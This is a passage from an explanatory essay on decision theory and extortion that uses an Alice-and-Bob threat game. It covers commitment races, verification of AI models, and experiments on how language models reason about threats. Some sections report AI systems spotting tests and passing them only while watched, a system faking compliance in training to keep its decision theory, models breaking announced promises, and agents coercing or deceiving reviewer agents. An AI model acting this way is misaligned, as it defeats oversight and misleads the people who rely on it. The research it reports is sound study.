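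It also matters whether a simulation gives Alice Bob's probabilities or his actual choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Learning that a robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help an opponent, but someone who can predict its random number generator can win every round. If Bob concedes some of the time and Alice can predict his draw, she is in the same position as if his bank had published the draw in advance. Bob therefore needs a source of randomness that threateners can't predict.

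### What Alice can check

A law against paying is easiest for Alice to verify, since anyone can read it, but she still has to guess whether Bob would pay in secret. A record showing that his account is frozen is better evidence of whether he would pay, regardless of how he reasons or what he thinks of her.

Even a threatener who has Bob's source code, and so the whole procedure by which he decides, may not know how he will behave. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes programs that can read each other's code completely and still cooperate when one would expect them to defect, or the reverse. One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is generous enough, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate, even though it looks circular for each to cooperate only after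 proving that the other will.

Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. DupocBot and CupodBot each take only a few lines to write, but what they would do against each other was still an open problem in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues have now solved it for a specific proof system, showing that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

No general method can determine from code what every possible program will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, cite this as one obstacle to program equilibrium in practice. Another is that rules like CliqueBot's fail when two programs are written in trivially different ways. The researchers propose using language models to interpret code approximately. This might help Alice predict what an ordinary program will do, but her predictions may fall short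 of the 91 percent accuracy Bob needs. Bob could make her task easier by using a simple program with one line that forbids payment.

If Bob is a neural network, Alice can learn much less by reading his weights, which Lin and colleagues describe as millions of opaque parameters that other agents can't interpret. But she can run a copy of Bob, send it her letter a thousand times, and count how often it pays, without understanding how it decides.

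Tests of this kind are convincing only if Bob behaves the same way when the letter is real. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that a company initially thinks has a 50 percent chance of being malicious. If a malicious system would write harmful code in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not they were tests, then passing 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But a system that recognizes tests can pass them all and misbehave afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they switched to a low-emission mode during inspections. The paper gives an early example in which an AI system, Claude 3.7, recognized in its written reasoning that it was being tested.

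This problem is worse for threats because Bob wants Alice to think he would refuse, whatever he would really do. If he can recognize a test, he will refuse in it even if he would pay a real demand, so she learns almost nothing from a thousand refusals. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests can deter such behavior only if the agent can't distinguish them from real situations. Alice could make her tests realistic by copying the letter, the account balance and the deadline, but she can't easily copy everything else Bob might check, such as whether the money actually left his account on earlier occasions.

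A record of real threats avoids this difficulty, but agents that successfully refuse threats receive few of them, and people often have reason to hide that they gave in. An AI system's developer may also have replaced the model since the last threat, in which case Alice would be judging the new model by its predecessor's record.

The agent Alice tests may also differ from the one that answers her letter. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the other side could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that a provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a model's computation correctly without revealing the weights. Bob could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of his model and prove that this exact model answers Alice's letter with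 a refusal.

Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for models the size of LLaMA-2, so even a short refusal could take hours to prove. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise finds that the method works for small models but that generating proofs takes too much computation for the most advanced ones. Rerunning the model and comparing its internal states with those the provider reported takes less computation, but a dishonest provider could write the answer first and compute matching states afterwards.

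Even a perfect proof would show only how the model answers one input. It wouldn't show that the same model will control the money when the real letter comes, or that Bob's owner won't step in and pay. To guarantee both, someone would have to give the model sole control of the account, and that arrangement lies outside the model's reasoning.

### Verifying what Bob would have done

If Bob's policy of refusing works, Alice never sends the letter and he never has to refuse. She therefore has to know what he would do in a situation his policy is meant to prevent. This is easy if his account is frozen, because he couldn't pay in any situation that left the freeze in place. If his refusal depends on his reasoning instead, she has to work out what he would conclude.

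Alice can't tell whether Bob will refuse her demand just by learning that he is updateless. He refuses only if, by his prior beliefs, people like her are at least 91 percent accurate and enough other targets refuse. If he started out thinking that most threateners are careless, he pays. Alice would have to know both his prior beliefs and his way of choosing, and repeat his calculation without serious errors. But she doesn't need to know either if she can establish in some other way that he refuses.

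DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that others would believe that an agent is updateless. Agents normally use what they have learned, so observers will expect this one to do so when a threat arrives. Its ordinary decisions won't correct that expectation, because an updateless agent and an updating one act alike in most of them and act differently only in rare cases like Bob's.

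DiGiovanni describes a harder version of the problem in bargaining between AI systems. One system may want to check that the other isn't demanding more just because it expects a safety net if talks fail. The first system would have to find out what the other would have demanded if it had believed there was no safety net. Running the other system once isn't enough, because its demand may depend on everything it took in between forming that belief and making the demand.

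The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, lists this among its open problems. Some of the most promising agreements it studies assume that each side can verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments, and it is looking for versions that don't need this assumption. Its example of a credible commitment is an AI system that hands a negotiation to a subagent bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. Bob could hand control of his account to a subagent with no authority to pay, and Alice would then only have to check the subagent's instructions and whether Bob could change them.

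## Threateners who commit first or do not respond

So far, Alice has worked out what Bob would do and then chosen her best response. Refusing benefits Bob because he holds firm and Alice adapts. But Alice could instead commit to threatening Bob whatever he does, and leave him to adapt.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a policy without knowing the other's choice, and each can then tell which policy the other chose. Alice can threaten Bob regardless of what he would do, which makes her an unresponsive threatener, or she can threaten him only if he would pay. Bob can refuse everyone, or he can "pay the committed", which means paying only those who would have threatened him in any case.

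| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob pays the committed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens whatever he would do | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Alice threatens only payers | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |

In the bottom right cell, Bob would refuse an Alice who threatens only payers, so she leaves him alone.

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, Bob refuses everyone and Alice threatens only payers. She would lose $500 by threatening him anyway, and he would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay. In the other, Alice threatens Bob regardless of what he would do, and he pays. He would lose another $9,000 by refusing, and she would lose $1,000 by switching to threatening only payers.

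The table assumes that Bob can tell the two kinds of Alice apart. If he can't, because both have wired up the button and their letters read the same, then paying the committed kind means paying both, and the bottom right cell becomes $11,000 for Alice and $9,000 for Bob. The same two equilibria remain, but Alice would now do just as well against a paying Bob by threatening only payers, so she has less reason to risk threatening refusers too.

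Being updateless doesn't tell Bob which equilibrium he is in. He picks the policy with the highest value by his prior beliefs, and those beliefs have to cover how threateners become unresponsive. Let s be the chance that he meets someone who will threaten him whatever his policy is. Let m be the chance that he meets someone who would commit to threatening him only if she expected him to pay the committed. Refusing everyone costs him 10,000s on average, and paying the committed costs him 1,000(s + m). Refusing is better when

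m > 9s.

If s is 1 percent and m is 20 percent, refusing costs $100 and paying costs $210, so he refuses. If s is 5 percent and m is still 20 percent, refusing costs $500 and paying costs $250, so he pays, although he is equally updateless in both cases.

Alice may be updateless too. If she thinks Bob refuses everyone with probability y, committing to threaten him changes her expected wealth by 1,000(1 − y) − 500y, which is positive when y is below two thirds. If y is one half, she therefore commits and expects to gain $250. If she then meets the Bob who put s at 1 percent, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing, even though both followed the best policy given their own beliefs.

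### Commitment races

Each of them wants the other to have to take its choice as given. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes the resulting contest, in which each party tries to commit before it learns of a commitment by the other that it would have to adapt to. He is mainly concerned with agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

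An agent commits "first" here if the other agent finds out about the commitment while still free to adapt to it. If Alice predicts in March that Bob will arrange to have his account frozen in June, and therefore decides to leave him alone, then Bob committed first, even though the freeze comes after her decision.

Agents racing to commit first would all do better if they learned about one another and thought carefully before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest, when it knows less. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about bargaining and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand beyond the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later they go to war.

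The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable standards of fairness, but they can differ considerably. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and the second can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system about 67 hours and the second about 33, because the first could have gained twice as much. If the first system insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second on Nash, together they demand nearly 117 hours.

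Kokotajlo presents this as a risk but says he isn't certain that it is a big problem. He considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, which no person can do. It might also make credible threats more easily, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is no government.

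In his view, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so updateless reasoning may be a way of entering the race. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he had no way to commit to it.

### When both agents want to decide first

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (UDT is updateless decision theory), decision theorist Abram Demski argues that updateless agents have trouble coordinating with each other, though he still thinks updatelessness gets a lot right. An updateless agent has the advantage over an agent that adapts, because it has in effect already decided. But two updateless agents have to decide at the same time, which Demski compares to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking, a bad way to coordinate. Each agent wants to understand how the other's behavior depends on its own and to set the rules first, so they race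 to make what he calls "the most uninformed decision." Making that decision quickly is also hard, because choosing a whole policy is more complicated than choosing one act.

An agent with limited computing power may want to avoid thinking, because thinking is a way of learning. Suppose the stranger in the counterfactual mugging replaces his coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. A player who hasn't worked out the digit wants to be someone who pays. Once she works it out and finds that she has lost, she has the same reason to keep her $100 that she had when she saw heads.

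Bob faces a similar trade-off when he thinks about Alice. If he studies her carefully, he may conclude that she threatens people regardless of how they would respond, and then he will want to pay. If she can foresee that he would reason this way and pay, she has a reason to become that kind of threatener. He can protect himself by choosing his policy before he thinks about her, but then he may choose a bad one. He can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything he had learned.

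Yudkowsky thinks an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. That seems right, so Bob can read as much as he likes about Alice. His earlier beliefs still have to determine which facts about her will change what he does. If his policy makes an exception for unresponsive threateners, some people will become unresponsive to get paid, but without one he loses everything whenever he meets someone who was already unresponsive. How he should weigh these risks depends on s and m, which other agents may estimate quite differently.

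In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents are basically playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each avoids making its demand depend on the other's, because an agent that waits to see the other's demand gives up its influence over that demand. The more each agent expects the other to give way, the more reason it has to be aggressive. Nothing guarantees that they start from the same beliefs, so each may expect the other to give way.

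Demski traces the lack of shared beliefs to updatelessness. People can often predict one another because they have spent years learning about the same world. Agents that reason from behind a veil of ignorance set aside what they have learned, so they lose the beliefs they would have shared and can't check that they are behind the same veil.

Intelligent agents can still end up in a fight. Afterward, both sides can see an agreement they would have preferred, but each may have chosen reasonably given what it believed beforehand. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and he thinks aggressive demands will be unusual because they are riskier than fair ones. But he disagrees with people who are confident that updatelessness removes the problem.

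### Making early commitment pointless

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when someone appears to be committed. In the ultimatum game, his responder accepts an unfair offer with the same probability no matter when or how the proposer committed to it, so the proposer gains nothing by committing earlier. He expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives nobody a reason to be more stubborn than the other side or to think one level further ahead. He concedes that he can't derive such a way of playing from first principles, and says he was describing properties a solution ought to have.

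Bob could take the same attitude to Alice. When her letter arrives, he would ask why she became unresponsive. If she did so because she expected people like him to pay, a policy of refusing her would have removed her reason, so he would refuse.

DiGiovanni objects that a policy like this works only if other agents choose their policies in response to it. Bob doesn't choose his policy in response to theirs, because he doesn't want them to exploit him, and Alice can reason the same way. A proposer could decide to punish every responder whose idea of fairness differs from hers, so that responders would do better to adopt her idea. Bob hopes Alice will leave him alone once she sees that he never pays, while Alice hopes Bob will pay once he sees that she never relents. The logic of commitment doesn't seem to make his hope more reasonable than hers.

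The problem would disappear if all capable agents settled on the same policy and knew it. Yudkowsky doubted that two very intelligent agents would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and suspected that they could work out something better. He recommends the same suspicion about commitment races. DiGiovanni replies that both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to achieve it, while in bargaining they want different outcomes.

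He also doubts that intelligence will make agents converge on the same way of bargaining. The best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining, so an agent whose opponents mostly gave in will learn different habits from one whose opponents mostly resisted. Two agents with the same decision theory can still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. It also isn't safe to assume that agents will solve the problem once they are clever enough, because their opponents may be just as clever, and making a chess program stronger doesn't help it beat a copy of itself.

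Extra intelligence can even be a handicap. In a discussion below Demski's essay, one commenter proposes that an updateless driver should swerve for an ordinary madman but crash into a smart opponent who has turned himself into a madman to exploit her. This policy removes a smart opponent's reason to go mad. Another commenter asks how a human should play Chicken against a machine that chooses by searching for proofs and has enough computing power to simulate him. The human would win by driving straight, because the machine would predict this, conclude that swerving gets it the best result, and swerve.

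The machine could avoid this only by treating a fact it had already proved about its opponent as something its own choice could still affect. The second commenter points out that nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general.

### Stones and boulders

Samin worked out a rule that lets a target concede some of the time without inviting threats. He advises applying it even to a stone with "Threat" written on it, which will do the same thing however the target responds, because targets who respond to what a threatener does and ignore what goes on inside it will have far fewer stones thrown at them.

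Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects that a driver should obviously swerve when a boulder rolls toward his car. The driver should also swerve for a charging animal that is too simple to model his reasoning. But if drivers swerve for boulders, threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or to avoid thinking about their targets.

Samin answers that whether the driver should swerve depends on why the boulder is there. If a landslide put it there, he should swerve, because swerving doesn't cause more landslides. If someone turned herself into a boulder because she expected drivers to swerve, she is making a threat and he should hold his course, even if she never thought about him in particular.

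A threatener might also delegate the threat to someone who cannot respond to the target, instead of becoming unresponsive itself. Alice can leave the button with a clerk who has no authority to disarm it, just as Bob can send a lawyer who has no authority to pay. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to offer a refund. Defenders of the rule say that the target is still dealing with whoever sent the delegate, and should respond to the sender's reasons.

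Samin's answer gives the right test, but Bob may not be able to apply it. If he can't see where a threat came from, he has to go by how common each origin is. By the earlier calculation, he should refuse only if fewer than one in ten of the threats he would receive as a payer would still come if he were a refuser. If more than a tenth of the boulders on his road are natural, Alice can profit by making hers look natural too. Elhauge's test for telling threats from warnings also depends on history that Alice has good reason to hide.

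Knowing how a threatener became unresponsive may not tell the target whether to refuse. Suppose Alice committed herself years ago to threatening everyone she met because she had noticed that most people pay. She became unresponsive for gain, so on Samin's account Bob should refuse her. But she based her decision on other people's behavior, and nothing about Bob affected it. If he reasons very differently from those people, his refusing would not have stopped her, and he loses $10,000 for nothing. Refusing makes sense only if he has reason to think that her expectations reflected how agents like him behave, or that later threateners will learn from the result.

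### What could favor one side

If the logic of commitment is the same for both sides, the outcome may depend on practical differences between threatening and refusing.

Several things help targets. An unresponsive threatener loses $500 every time she meets someone who refuses, while a refuser loses nothing as long as nobody threatens him. Only an agent with unusual values or very little to lose would keep making threats among refusers. DiGiovanni notes that more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, and that evolution tends to produce a liking for fairness. Threateners can't count on meeting agents that simply adapt to threats, because most minds that evolved or were trained among other agents will have some defenses against exploitation. Targets can also help one another. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon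 where the police are effective.

Other differences also help threateners. They choose whom to threaten, when to do it and how much to demand. People often give in to threats, and an AI system that learns from people or defers to them may do the same. The stakes also favor Alice over Bob, since she risks $500 to gain $1,000 while he risks $10,000 to save $1,000. She threatens him if she thinks there is an even chance that he refuses everyone, and he pays if he thinks there is an even chance that the threat would have come whatever his policy was.

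With different stakes, the same doubts would favor Bob. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost Alice $9,000 and do Bob only $2,000 of harm. Threatening him would then make sense only if she were more than 90 percent sure he would pay, and he would do better to refuse if refusing prevented more than half of such threats. When both sides are unsure about each other, a threat is more likely to succeed the less it costs to carry out and the more harm it would do.

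### Open-minded updatelessness

An early commitment can also go wrong because the agent overlooked a possibility. Open-minded updatelessness, an idea from 2023, is a way to correct this. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it does what a wiser version of its past self, who had known of that possibility, would have wanted to commit to doing. It still refuses to act on information that would weaken its bargaining position.

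Suppose Bob settled on refusing everyone without considering that somebody might threaten people regardless of how they would respond. Alice then threatens him in this way. If Bob is updateless in the ordinary way, he refuses and loses everything, because his prior beliefs gave this possibility no weight. If he is open-minded, he asks how common he would have thought such threateners were, had he considered them. If he would have said that one in five of the threats a payer receives would also come to a refuser, then paying was the better policy all along, and he pays. If he would have said one in twenty, he refuses, even though Alice has already threatened him.

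DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that were foolish by the agent's own standards. If the two AI systems dividing computing time went to war only because neither had heard of the other's idea of fairness, open-mindedness might prevent this. It would not help two systems that know both ideas and have overlooked nothing, but still insist on different ones, each judging that the other will probably back down.

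Another suggestion is that an agent should be updateless about observations but use every conclusion it reaches by reasoning, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. Demski leans this way, although he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. The drawback is that Bob would give in to any threatener whose stubbornness he could deduce, just as the proof-searching machine swerves for the human. Demski also wonders whether agents could learn when to be updateless instead of relying on fixed starting beliefs. Agents that had learned this from the same world might be more likely to coordinate, but he says this is unclear.

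### Whether external binding escapes the race

A frozen account makes Bob refuse everyone, whatever he believes about Alice, but it doesn't determine what she does. If she wires up the button first and finds out about the freeze afterward, she loses $500 and he loses everything. She can also arrange never to look at the register. In Chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold can't see whether her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel, so if he knows about the blindfold, he has no reason to throw it out. External binding gives Bob a commitment that is easy to verify, but he still has to make it before Alice commits.

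In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done so. Both commitments are then perfectly credible, but the demands cannot both be met because they add up to 120 percent of the resource.

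It can be reasonable for each system to take this risk. Suppose a clash leaves both with nothing, a system that sees the other's lock in time settles for 40 percent of the resource and leaves the other 60, and two systems that hold back share equally. If q is the chance that the other system locks in its demand, a system expects 60(1 − q) percent from locking and 50(1 − q) + 40q percent from holding back. Locking is better whenever q is below one in five. In the equilibrium where both systems randomize, each locks in its demand one time in five, they clash one time in 25, and each expects 48 percent, compared with 50 percent if neither could lock in a demand. The Center's remedy, safe Pareto improvements, would reduce the damage from clashes without changing what either side demands.

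If everyone knew who had committed first, the second party could adapt and the two would avoid a clash. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies games in which players commit in a known order. Each player can make a conditional commitment, which is a rule for responding to the actions of players who commit later. The paper proves that with two players, committing first is never worse than committing second. In Alice and Bob's case, it is strictly better. Bob keeps his $10,000 if he commits first, and Alice gets $11,000 if she does.

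In a three-player game, committing first can be a disadvantage. In one such game, a player gets 1 point by committing first and 2 by committing last, because an ally with the same interests is better placed to threaten the third player and needs to commit first. A target with a powerful protector might likewise do better to wait until the protector has declared its position.

Harrenstein and colleagues take the order in which players commit as given, whereas a commitment race is about how that order comes about. They also describe a game in which either player can gain by committing and convincing the other. If both commit and neither convinces the other, both get nothing.

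One proposed protocol would establish an order among commitments by delaying when they become binding. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time of each. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period. Before that period ended, its maker would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and would open the decision afterwards. The party that published later could make its decision depend on the earlier party's, but not the other way round.

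Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken have three minutes before they meet. Each loses 100 points in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and one who swerves loses 20. After one second, the first driver commits to going straight. The other makes the same commitment one second later, before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash. A one-minute waiting period gives him time to submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if she doesn't withdraw hers, so she goes straight and he swerves.

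Both drivers can do better if one more rule lets the first driver make her decision depend on a later offer. The other driver offers that they both stop, that he publicly admits she won, and that he pays her 1 point. She then gets 11 points instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

The protocol works only if agents can't easily commit themselves outside it, so most of the important agents would have to adopt it and penalize outside commitments. A driver who wants a reputation for ruthlessness could still decline to withdraw. Agents would also still race to publish first. If Alice published her threat before Bob had published anything, he would pay her $1,000 to avoid the button.

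Bob has an advantage in that race because he can publish a general refusal years before he hears of Alice. Whoever runs the system could also help him by declining to record threats, much as courts won't enforce a contract to extort money. That would help against an AI that had no other way to make its threats credible, but it wouldn't stop Alice, who can wire up her button without anyone's permission.

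## How present AI systems reason about threats

The case for updateless refusal applies to an AI agent only if the agent chooses its policy using its prior beliefs and still follows that policy when a threat arrives. A language model's way of making decisions, if it has a consistent one, comes from the text it learned from and the training that followed, rather than from a decision theory that developers wrote into it. A model can also recommend one decision theory and act on another, so its stated views are poor evidence of how it would respond to a threat.

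### What models say about decision theory

Some recent models endorse functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends refusing threats. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, from tests of its earlier Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory (EDT) more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation.

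A model that favors EDT won't necessarily refuse threats. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail problem, EDT and CDT agents both pay, and only the FDT agent refuses. DTBench, a set of test questions about decision theory, scores each answer by whether it agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. These scores help predict what a model would do in Newcomb's problem, where EDT and FDT lead to the same choice, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it would refuse a threat.

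A stated preference for FDT is more relevant to her, but a model that has read the arguments for FDT can repeat their conclusion without applying it when it has money to lose.

### Training a model toward CDT

The research note's main experiment used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters trained it by reinforcement learning, sampling many of its answers, scoring them, and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely.

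Each of the 32 training prompts described a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the model. In one, the model is one of two stallholders at a fair who must each hold their price (cooperate) or slash it (defect), and the other stallholder is the same model reading the same instructions. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets anything. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

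For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, as it would with any other mixture. If training runs to the end, every copy defects and earns 0 points, although each would have earned 1 point if all had cooperated. This scoring method builds in CDT's reasoning because it evaluates each answer while holding the others fixed.

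After 70 steps of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes, it switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT on 24 questions, and switched the other way on two. The net shift was about 32 percent of the answers that had favored only EDT. The training rewarded only choices in games, so the change in the model's abstract opinions was a side effect.

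The change depended on how the question was worded. Before training, the model never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. After training, it agreed 18 times. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its written reasoning on that question, it tended to end up agreeing with LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

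The experimenters present this as showing that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. Ordinary multi-agent training might push models toward CDT much more weakly, or developers might easily undo the push with further training. The experimenters have no good estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

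The experiment also contained no threats. The twin dilemma depends on FDT's logical notion of causation, while the case for refusing Alice rests mostly on updatelessness, so a model could in principle stop cooperating with its twin and still refuse her. The result is still somewhat concerning, because when Kimi rejected CDT, it mostly favored FDT or updateless theories, so the theories that lost support included those that recommend refusing.

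### What training would do to a refuser

Similar scoring would probably teach an agent to pay Alice. Suppose a developer trains Bob's AI agent in a simulation where Alice knows the agent's current chance of paying and writes only if it is above one third. The agent initially pays half the time, so Alice writes. Bob is left with $9,000 when the agent pays and nothing when it refuses, so training makes paying more likely until the agent always pays.

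If the agent starts out paying 20 percent of the time, Alice sends no letters, so there are no replies to score. But if a few letters arrive by mistake, paying scores higher than refusing each time. The agent's chance of paying gradually rises above one third, Alice starts writing regularly, and the agent ends up paying her every time. If the agent had always refused, Bob would have kept his $10,000 except after those few mistaken letters. The scoring doesn't count this benefit because it only compares replies to letters that have already arrived.

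A developer could avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. If Alice examined several versions of the agent and the developer kept the one that ended up richest, it would be one that refuses threats. Topper's simulation selected among whole agents in roughly this way. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether training rewards single replies or whole policies, and a developer who has never thought about threats may not notice which it does.

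Some alignment researchers argue that a system might resist such training. If a system has goals that extend beyond training, and knows that training will change its decision theory, then by its current theory the change will usually make it worse at pursuing those goals. This gives it a reason to answer as its trainers want while keeping its current theory for later. The argument has the same form as the better-known worry that an AI system might protect its goals from training.

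The argument applies more to some changes than to others. CDT Bob would welcome training that made him a refuser before Alice assesses him, though not in a case like Retro Blackmail. An FDT agent would resist becoming a CDT agent. Welcoming or resisting training in this way requires a system that understands its own training and plans around it, which the Kimi experiment wasn't designed to look for. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so the attitudes of early systems may influence what later ones do.

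### Cooperating with similar models

Kundu and colleagues studied what models do when they have reason to think another agent decides as they do. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a score, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similar the other player was. They sampled each decision ten times.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given similarity scores, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, and the model went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

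The models' written reasoning helps explain the pattern. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to work out which choice had the higher expected payoff. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, if the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s − 1 and defecting has one of 2 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 75 percent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent that it couldn't influence, in line with CDT. The models rarely expressed concern for the other player's welfare.

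This is evidence that models can act on something other than CDT, and that some can adjust to a stated probability much as updateless Bob adjusts to Alice's accuracy. It isn't evidence of updatelessness, because a player in the twin dilemma has no bad news to disregard, while Bob has to refuse after receiving Alice's letter.

The experiment also suggests that someone could manipulate such an agent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random similarity scores. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated much less when the experimenters described differences instead of similarities. An agent that refuses only accurate threateners could be exploited if it were this easy to influence, because Alice could announce that she is careless and writes to everyone.

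### Breaking promises

When Bob's agent announces that it never pays, Alice has to decide whether to believe it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce when they can privately do something else.

The researchers used six standard games with three to five players, including one in which someone must volunteer to take a loss and another in which fishers share a lake. Each of nine models was given the rules and every player's public announcement, including its own, and then privately chose an action. The researchers sampled each decision five times and took the most common answer. Overall, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two actions, they did so more than 70 percent of the time when it was profitable. When models broke a promise, their reasoning usually showed no awareness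 that they were doing so.

The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and assigned them to the models so that every model had the same opportunities. They argue that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own too. That seems plausible but is untested here, and a model might be less likely to keep a promise that someone else wrote for it.

Even an ideal updateless agent might break these promises. The games were one-shot, nobody could penalize a deviation, and no other player had examined the agent to see whether it would keep its word, so a policy of keeping promises would have gained it nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that these models would drop a refusal that was protecting them. It does support Schelling's point that announcements alone convince nobody. If Alice uses a language model to make her threats, Bob likewise has little reason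 to believe them unless she has wired up the button.

### Models under threat

The most recent test of models under threat is by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They told one AI agent to get its way with another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of their settings, the second agent was a reviewer that had to approve or reject a flawed proposal according to a written policy. The coercing agent had tools that could actually harm the reviewer's work or a named person within the scenario.

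Coercion was the least effective of the three tactics. Telling the first agent to use it raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. This was partly because some models wouldn't make threats. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, expressed a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs.

When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80 percent of the time and said it did not affect their assessment 77 percent of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the reviewers who approved may have found the accompanying arguments convincing, or that the arguments may have let them give in to the threat without appearing to.

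This kind of reviewer resists threats without a policy about them, because its job is to compare a proposal with a document, and the threat isn't in the document. Bob could get some of the same protection by telling his agent to pay only what a contract says he owes. But no reviewer refused in order to discourage threats, or because of the coercion itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, adding in 13 percent of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

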